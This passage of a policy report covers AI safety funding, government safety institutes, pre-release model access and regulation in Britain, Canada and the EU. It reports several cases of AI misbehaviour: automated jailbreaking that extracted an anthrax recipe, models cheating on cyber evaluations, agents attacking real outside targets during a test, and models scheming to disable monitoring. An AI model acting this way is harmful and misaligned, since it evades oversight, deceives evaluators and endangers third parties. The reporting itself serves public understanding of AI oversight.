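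The fund's money comes from public and private backers in several countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences also back the fund, as do Canadian and Australian public bodies. Most of these backers' contributions are unpublished, so the British taxpayer's share is unclear. The American government has a similar arrangement. Its National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $5 million.

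Canada's part in the Alignment Project shows how little money may cross a border even in an international fund. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, committed $1 million (presumably Canadian dollars) to the project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The money supports four Canadian projects at up to $165,000 a year each. The competition is international, with shared advisers and a shared agenda, but Canada's contribution appears to stay in Canada. This arrangement is common in international science, and finance ministries accept it more readily than paying for laboratories abroad, though it doesn't help countries that have no money to contribute.

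The other programmes are more clearly national. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. They aim to protect the infrastructure and institutions that use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets, rather than change how the models behave. In June 2025 CIFAR announced its first "Catalyst Grants" for AI safety, for ten projects under a new national programme (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). AI Forge, a joint programme of two US federal agencies, offers awards of about $1.5 million for work on the interpretability and control of AI, and only American universities can apply.

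Public programmes can also be short-lived. In February the British government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" (*The Alignment Project*), though it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round's grants, of between £50,000 and £1 million, can pay for a few researchers for a few years. A university in a country with no safety programme of its own would be taking a risk if it relied on one of these grants to create a permanent post.

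Chipmakers can now rival governments as funders of AI safety research. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power, valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its whole first round. But the gift is tied to one country, and while computing power lets researchers run larger experiments, it doesn't cover their salaries.

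Outside these programmes, some European money for AI safety in the broad sense comes from ordinary foundations. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* describes a pool of money from 14 foundations that supports 30 organisations, many of which campaign on European policy. The fund considers the field under-resourced and says that civil society groups want to do far more of this work than it can pay for, though it has an interest in saying so because it is trying to attract more foundations. Manifund's table omits these groups, so it understates European money for AI safety in this sense.

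### China's missing donors

Of all countries, China least fits the picture of AI safety as a field funded by philanthropy. It ranks second in the number of AI safety articles, broadly defined, but independent safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Its author, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could find only an underfunded doctorate or one of a handful of jobs. In San Francisco or London, people with the same interest can have well-paid careers.

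China has 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion, compared with 989 worth $8.4 trillion in the United States. One or two of the Chinese billionaires could pay for a sizeable AI safety field, and ChinaTalk blames the country's charity rules for the shortage of private funding. After a series of scandals, the Charity Law of 2016 required charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it placed charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The state welcomes private money for schools, health care and poverty relief, but it does not want independent organisations that set a political agenda. A foundation that paid outsiders to criticise the country's leading AI companies would be close to what the law was meant to prevent.

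The argument is plausible but probably incomplete. Chinese donors could legally give to a university, so the law alone does not explain why so few seem to fund this subject. Research can also go ahead without donors. The people who wrote China's articles had salaries, probably mostly from universities, state research bodies and companies. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) summarises one possible source of funding, a programme of China's national science foundation on "interpretable and generalizable" AI. Work on making models easier to interpret would count as safety research in the broad sense, but the programme does not use that label, and its other topics include scientific computing. Companies also pay for some work. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

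Direct comparisons of national spending are misleading because the totals depend on what is counted. A narrow count of grants would put China near zero. A broad count would have to include some fraction of its large science budget, and the total would depend almost entirely on the fraction chosen. The same difficulty applies to Germany and India, which also publish a great deal but barely appear in the donors' lists. The lists can show who pays for people outside government and industry to work on severe risks, and in China almost nobody does.

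### Dependence on foreign donors

Critics of foreign funding worry that it makes local groups fragile, because a donor can lose interest or go bankrupt. They also worry that officials and colleagues may distrust these groups, seeing them as branches of foreign organisations.

The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 is the best available test of the first worry. His charitable fund had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million between February and August of that year. The bankruptcy then forced many recipients to return money they had received after mid-August. Most of the field survived, but in Latin America the collapse caused outreach to be cancelled across the region's effective altruist community, the source of much of the local interest in AI safety. Two of the region's best-known AI safety programmes have since closed, though no one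 has shown that the collapse was the cause.

FTX's grantees in California lost their grants too, so having a foreign donor doesn't fully explain the closures. A more likely reason the Californian groups fared better is that they could turn to Coefficient Giving or Tallinn, whose staff and advisers already knew them. If so, groups are fragile when they have only one possible funder, whatever its nationality. The evidence is thin because nobody seems to have counted the closures by country, and the Latin American projects were younger and smaller than most of the British and American ones, which would have made them more likely to fail anyway.

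Domestic or public money would not necessarily be safer. A British university that had planned on a second round of the Alignment Project would have been disappointed within six months. Funding can also shrink without a bankruptcy, as when the Long-Term Future Fund's grants fell from over $5 million a year to $1.2 million.

Suspicion of foreign-funded groups is harder to measure, but Coefficient Giving does have an agenda. Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for people to found new safety organisations, offers from $200,000 to over $200 million and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A group in Nairobi that thinks the most urgent danger is automated fraud against people with cheap phones would be rejected. It could rewrite its proposal around a risk the donor recognises, but that would give its neighbours grounds to suspect it of following the donor's agenda.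 The same worry arises in rich countries. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the two companies had joined the project "amid questions over digital sovereignty". Britain can outvote its donors, while a student group in Buenos Aires with one grant has very little bargaining power.

Defenders of foreign grants reply that no local money was available, which looks largely correct in Latin America. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research in general but have no identifiable programme for safety. The large sums in the region went to LatamGPT, a language model built in Chile to represent Latin America better, with support from a development bank and Amazon's cloud business. Without foreign grants, most of the region's courses and fellowships on severe AI risks would probably never have started.

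The reply justifies a first grant better than a tenth. If donors always pay, a ministry has little reason to create a budget line, and the group has little reason to spend a year asking for one. Local donors can appear once a field exists, as in Germany, where Beckers was supporting groups within a few years of the first ones starting. But he is a wealthy technology investor in a country with many of them. Elsewhere, a group is more likely to find a second foreign funder than a local one. A second foreign funder would make the group less likely to collapse when its main donor leaves, but would do very little to persuade a sceptical official that the group sets its own priorities.

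## How did AI safety institutes spread from Britain to other governments?

Britain created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, hiring its own researchers so that it could form a view of frontier models without relying on donors or on the companies that build them. Several other governments have since set up similar bodies, and an international network now has ten members. But the British institute became influential largely because American companies let it test their most capable models before release, and few other institutes outside the United States seem to have had that access.

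### What Britain set up

Britain's institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. What they told him therefore formed part of the case for a government body to test their companies' models.

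Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. It replaced the less permanent Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a parliamentary committee that the institute was the first state-backed organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), compared the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik.

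At first the institute's remit covered AI safety in both senses. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed bias and misinformation among the risks it would study, and also the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of people losing control of AI completely. By 2026 The New York Times's description of its work included cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, but did not mention bias.

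Developers give the institute their models to test under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. Its staff then try to make the models do something dangerous. The New York Times watched four of them ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Other tests measure what a model can do when it complies with requests. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

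After a test, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix any problems. The institute publishes some results and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies. It also funds outside research through the grant programmes already described.

The institute has no regulatory power over developers, and they do not tell it how they trained their models. Because much of its work is private, outsiders can't easily tell how often that work has led a developer to change a model.

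Britain's AI Safety Institute has grown quickly, from two dozen researchers in early 2024 to about 100 employees of all kinds by May 2026. The government has backed it with £360 million (about $480 million). Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure is not annual, but even spread over ten years it would come to $48 million a year, nearly five times the American amount.

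### Why other governments followed

Other governments endorsed Britain's AI Safety Institute before it had produced any results. The American, Singaporean, German, Canadian and Japanese governments all backed it at its launch, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted. At Bletchley, governments also agreed on an ambition to invest in public testing and share the results where relevant, according to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*.

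An institute is also easy for a government to agree to. A ministry can usually set one up without a new law and without first deciding whether to regulate AI companies. Many governments lack people who understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and an institute gives them some.

In April 2024 Britain made its institute even easier to copy by publishing Inspect, the software the institute uses to run evaluations, so that new institutes would not have to write their own. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened an institute the following year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped to organise the visit, calls the British institute a template for others. Interest grew again in April 2026, when the British institute tested Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at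 finding security flaws. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said afterwards that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Most of this testimony comes from British ministers or people who worked with the institute, and they have reasons to stress its influence. The United States also set up an institute in 2023, so the two are better seen as joint models for the later ones. Still, the timing fits the British account, since no other member of the network had such a body before Bletchley.

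### The ten members

In November 2024 ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The table lists the body that represents each member. A dash means there is no figure.

| Member | Body | Founded | Host | Staff or budget | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Industry and science ministry | – | Tests and monitors models |
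| Canada | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Industry and science ministry | – | Research and guidance on testing |
| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | – | Regulates, and can test models |
| France | INESIA | 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | – | Tests and guidance |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Agency of the economy ministry | – | Guidance and tests |
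| Kenya | No institute when it joined | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | – | Tests and guidance |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | State research institute under the science ministry | – | Tests and research |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office | About 100 staff, £360 million | Tests and research |
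| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 | Commerce department | About $10 million in 2026 | Tests and guidance |

Only the European body is a regulator. Any guidance the others write for developers is voluntary. China and India also have institutes but do not belong to the Network.

Where a government puts its AI safety institute affects whom the institute answers to. Britain's was still part of the technology ministry in April 2026, according to Reuters, but is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Singapore's is in a university, which probably makes it easier to hire researchers but puts it further from ministers.

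Countries can join the Network without having an institute, and Australia took part for more than a year before it had one. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) described how four Australian research groups, including a small security firm and a university institute, contributed to a joint test on the country's behalf. Kenya was the only member not on the department's list of attendees at the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. One absence proves little, but sending staff to regular technical meetings is a bigger burden for a government with no testing team.

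### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The institutes spread alongside a series of summits, which focused less on severe risk as more countries took part. At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science.

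The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the Network was later set up to carry it out. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The British institute then invited companies and researchers to a conference on how to write these frameworks.

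The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, covered safety alongside jobs, investment and AI for the public interest. Its main product was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain, which had started the summit series to discuss safety, complained that the statement contained too little on national security and global governance.

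The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the summits to take place in the Global South. NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India* put participation at nearly 300,000 and described a closing declaration that emphasised safety, regulation, inclusion and the leadership of developing nations. Safety was now one item on a much longer list. Most of the countries attending wanted to share in the benefits of a technology developed almost entirely elsewhere, and the declaration reflects that.

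Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists Geneva's two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. That puts safety higher on the agenda than it was in Paris, although safe use is broader than the severe risks discussed at Bletchley.

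The institutes have come to rely less on the summits. They met alongside machine-learning conferences in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego that December and Seoul in July 2026, though they also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. Their technical work can therefore continue even when heads of government would rather discuss investment, but fewer heads of government hear about it.

Leaders took up severe AI risk again in autumn 2026, outside the summit series. Canada's prime minister signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" launched at the United Nations in September, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. On 9 November President Macron of France held a remote meeting of governments and companies. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, backed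 evaluations that cover loss of control, with the less sensitive results going into a public directory. The announcement included no timetable or penalties, so it's too early to say whether it will have any effect.

### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both founding institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from using national security as a guise for regulation.

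The network's change of name could be read as a sign that governments were retreating from safety. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The points members agreed on in San Diego lend this reading some support. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them, and almost all are about method: evaluators should have a clear objective, describe what they did, estimate their uncertainty and write results that non-specialists can understand. None commits a member to look for any particular danger. The members had not even agreed whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

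The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a renewed focus on what the Network does best, the science of testing, which has to keep up with the models. There is a good case for this focus. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because one gave it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. Until they agree on test conditions, neither can rely on the other's results, and a small institute can't save effort by using a large one's. Measurement also directly affects safety. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so an evaluator who looks only at scores could badly misjudge what a model can do.

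The two founding institutes' work since their renaming fits the official explanation better. CAISI still tests whether models can help with cyber attacks and with biological and chemical weapons. When Britain renamed its institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Since then the British institute has studied loss of control, publishing tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and whether agents can escape from the closed environments that contain them. It has largely given up the work on bias that its launch statement promised, so it has retreated mainly from safety in the broad sense.

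The case that the name changes were a retreat is stronger for the Network itself, which has produced shared methods but has not agreed on which results would be alarming. A likely reason is that it would be hard to reach such an agreement with the United States, whose membership matters most because most of the leading developers are American. The Network may have chosen a name about measurement to keep the United States in. That is a guess, but it would explain why the name is even blander than "security".

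### What the Network produces

Britain became the Network's coordinator when the name changed. The coordinator organises the Network's work and turns its discussions into written guidance, but seems to have no authority over the other members. According to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Britain sees the role as a way to shape the science of evaluation worldwide.

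The Network's joint tests preceded this arrangement. In the third, published in July 2025, members tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The tests also covered several languages. Testing in different languages is one way members without a frontier developer can contribute something the large institutes lack.

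By the next Seoul meeting, in July 2026, the Network had completed its first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's four subjects: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and running and recording tests. The guidance builds on a document from the American standards agency that houses CAISI, and is meant for outside evaluators as much as governments.

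Members had left five questions open in San Diego, and by the Seoul meeting three members had each written about one. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators with little time and money to ask first which decision a test is meant to inform, then run quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. This advice is useful to a new institute with few staff, and an institute with £360 million would probably not have written it. The other two questions, about risk models and report templates, still had no paper of their own.

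### Who gets to test a model before release

With pre-release access, testers can get problems fixed before the public has the model. British pre-release testing had begun by February 2024. That April, Britain and the United States agreed to share access and test models jointly, and by the end of the year they had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. The table shows what is public about British access to later models.

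| Model | Date | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Late 2025 | Before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Pre-release version |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Tested, though Anthropic did not release it publicly |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | None before release |
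| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Uncertain, after an American request to withhold new models |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | Testing under way |

The list is probably incomplete. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in January 2026 which developers had given access, and replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

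The British institute, which has no power to regulate, was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The European Union, whose AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models, was largely left out of the discussions. It was unclear whether the office had access to the model, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS that cites Politico.

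American testers have better terms. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and it can run tests in classified settings. These agreements are voluntary too, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. The White House has also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September, so other governments cannot easily compare their terms with the American ones.

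In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could end foreign access. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traced the order to a dispute over a security flaw that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everybody. The order also covered people defending computer networks in allied countries. The government lifted it less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models before release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, but this testing did not keep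 the models available to users.

Delegates were still thinking about the order when the Network met in Seoul. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reported that they wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier next time. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, saw growing concern that American and Chinese controls could put every other country at a strategic disadvantage.

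Britain's position then worsened. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, though it gave comparable American bodies access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute's director had written to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5 instead, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, which reported it in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

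A delay would be much less serious than a refusal, but even a short one could matter, because an institute that receives a model a day before release has little chance of getting anything fixed. An American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy for every new frontier model, which would be consistent with Britain testing GPT-6 Astra before release. In October Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

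### Working without access

An institute without special access can still test a model once it is on sale. It learns a good deal about the model's safeguards, but less about what the model could do without them. If a chatbot refuses to design a toxin, the tester doesn't know whether the chatbot could design one for someone who got past the refusal. CAISI can find out more easily because it often receives models with the safeguards removed.

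Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are a partial substitute for access to closed models. Any institute with enough computing power can run them and try removing their safeguards. In July 2026 the British institute estimated that leading open-weight models matched, on cyber tasks, closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute in Seoul or Ottawa can study roughly the cyber capabilities that leading closed models had half a year ago. This is useful for research and for preparing defences, but less useful as a warning, because the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every few months by the British institute's measurements.

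Britain has also begun to share its findings through agreements with individual countries. Kendall proposed working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to exchange findings and possibly staff. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* lists the new Australian institute's tasks, which include testing and monitoring AI's capabilities and harms. In October Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Kenya and Singapore are outside that partnership, so the most sensitive findings may reach only some of the Network. If American companies stop giving Britain new models, Britain will have less to share with its partners.

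Institutes with access to AI models are also responsible for testing them safely. During a routine cyber test at the British institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute published an account of the incident, tightened its security and investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give a dangerous model to a new institute with a dozen staff if this could happen at the best-funded one.

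### Two international reviews of the science

Governments without a testing body can now read summaries of others' findings from two groups of experts. The older group writes the International AI Safety Report and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The British institute coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees advise, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and recommends no policies, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

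The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal link to governments. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the General Assembly appointed its 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three United Nations bodies had reviewed. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. At their first meeting, in March 2026, Guterres told them that their mandate was "intentionally broad", covering everything from frontier systems to the effects of AI already visible in societies and economies.

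The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) listed its seven subjects, which include health, agriculture, the economy, human rights, culture, child safety and security. These go well beyond even the broad sense of AI safety, but the report also covers the narrow sense. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported that the panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel also put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. The panel has no power to regulate. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to Engadget's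 *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

The two reviews are less independent than they look, because Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Their agreement about loss of control is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups. The panel does have broader accountability than the older report, because its members answer to an assembly in which every country has a vote.

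That political backing could also be a weakness. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with governments' needs. Donors could also exert pressure. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the United Nations had acknowledged conflicts of interest. So few donors fund research on severe risks that it would be difficult to find 40 experts, including some specialists in those risks, without such ties. The United Nations can require members to declare these ties, but it would need other sources of research money to avoid them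 altogether.

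## What have Britain, Canada and the European Union built?

Britain has a concentration of AI safety organisations and a well-funded institute, but no law on frontier models. Canada has no such law either, and much of its safety research grew out of one academic centre in Montreal. The European Union has a law on frontier models and has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Its member states do a good deal of AI safety research in the broad sense but much less in the narrow sense.

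### Britain's research groups

The centre of British AI safety research has moved from Oxford to London. Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was once part of Oxford University, are all based there. Smaller groups have also formed there, including Apollo Research, which was founded in 2023 and tests whether models deceive the people who run them. In December 2024 it reported that five leading models had each schemed against their developers in at least one test, for example by trying to switch off a monitoring system. The London Initiative for Safe AI provides shared offices for groups and independent researchers.

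Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but the university still has safety researchers in its science departments and a policy group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both of which also work on subjects other than AI safety.

This community helped Britain staff a government institute within months. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had earlier helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI. Few other governments could have hired people with that background at home.

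### Why Britain has no frontier AI statute

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. It wanted to stay flexible and encourage innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but two years later it still had not introduced a bill. Individual members of Parliament have introduced several, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

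The early institute may be one reason for the delay. Ministers can point to it when people ask what they are doing about frontier AI. It also depends on the goodwill of American companies, and a strict statute could damage that goodwill. Ministers have not given this explanation themselves, so it is only a guess.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill. British law applies to AI mostly at the point of use, so the burden falls on, for example, the employer who buys recruitment software rather than the company that built it. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also points out that regulators cannot test a system before release or block a dangerous one. The AI Security Institute can test models, but only when developers agree.

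The committee wants stricter duties for riskier systems and checks by everyone in the supply chain, from designers to users. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). A single independent body would set codes of practice and punish violations.

The committee is mostly concerned with AI safety in the broad sense, such as discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision. But its proposed prohibitions include developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with details to be decided after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That would be far stricter than anything in the EU's law.

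Several regulators had told the committee in February that their main problem was a lack of money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that the equality regulator's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. The witnesses preferred improving coordination among these regulators to creating a single new one, because AI raises different problems in different industries.

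They have a point about discrimination by a bank or an employer, which existing equality law already covers. But more money would not let any of them examine a frontier model before release. The committee's case for a new law is therefore strongest for severe risks, although the committee spent most of its effort on other harms.

A government spokesperson responded to the report by calling the British institute the best-resourced in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. The three, who are lawyers advising businesses, doubt that one regulator could know enough about both hospitals and law firms.

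### Canada: Mila and LawZero

Canada had a leading AI research centre long before it had much AI safety research. In 1993 Yoshua Bengio started the laboratory at the Université de Montréal that became Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. From 2017 the federal government helped fund Mila and similar institutes in Toronto and Edmonton, mainly to make Canada a leader in AI.

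Bengio changed his mind about the dangers of AI after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and he began to move his own research towards safety. He already had a university post, students and a reputation, so he did not need to persuade a donor to fund him. Others joined him in Montreal, including David Krueger, who had run a safety group at Cambridge.

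In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that grew out of Mila, with about $30 million in donations. Donors included Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, who also fund AI safety research elsewhere.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI. Most developers train agents, which earn rewards for achieving goals and so may learn to resist interference. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without having goals in the world. Engineers could use it to check an agent's proposed actions. It would estimate the probability that an action will cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability were too high.

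The Scientist AI may have to understand the world about as well as the agent does, or it will miss dangers that the agent can foresee. Someone could also easily misuse a good predictor by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer, which would turn it into an agent. The design might remove one source of danger, but developers would still have to choose not to use it as an agent.

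Mila's 46 safety papers put it second in the count of conference papers. It has more than a thousand researchers and students, and as a whole it has not become an AI safety institute. Because the field is small, a large centre can become important in it by moving only a fraction of its people.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. The country's AI safety institute, like Britain's, is not backed by a statute.

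### The AI Act and models with systemic risk

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these fall under AI safety in the narrow sense.

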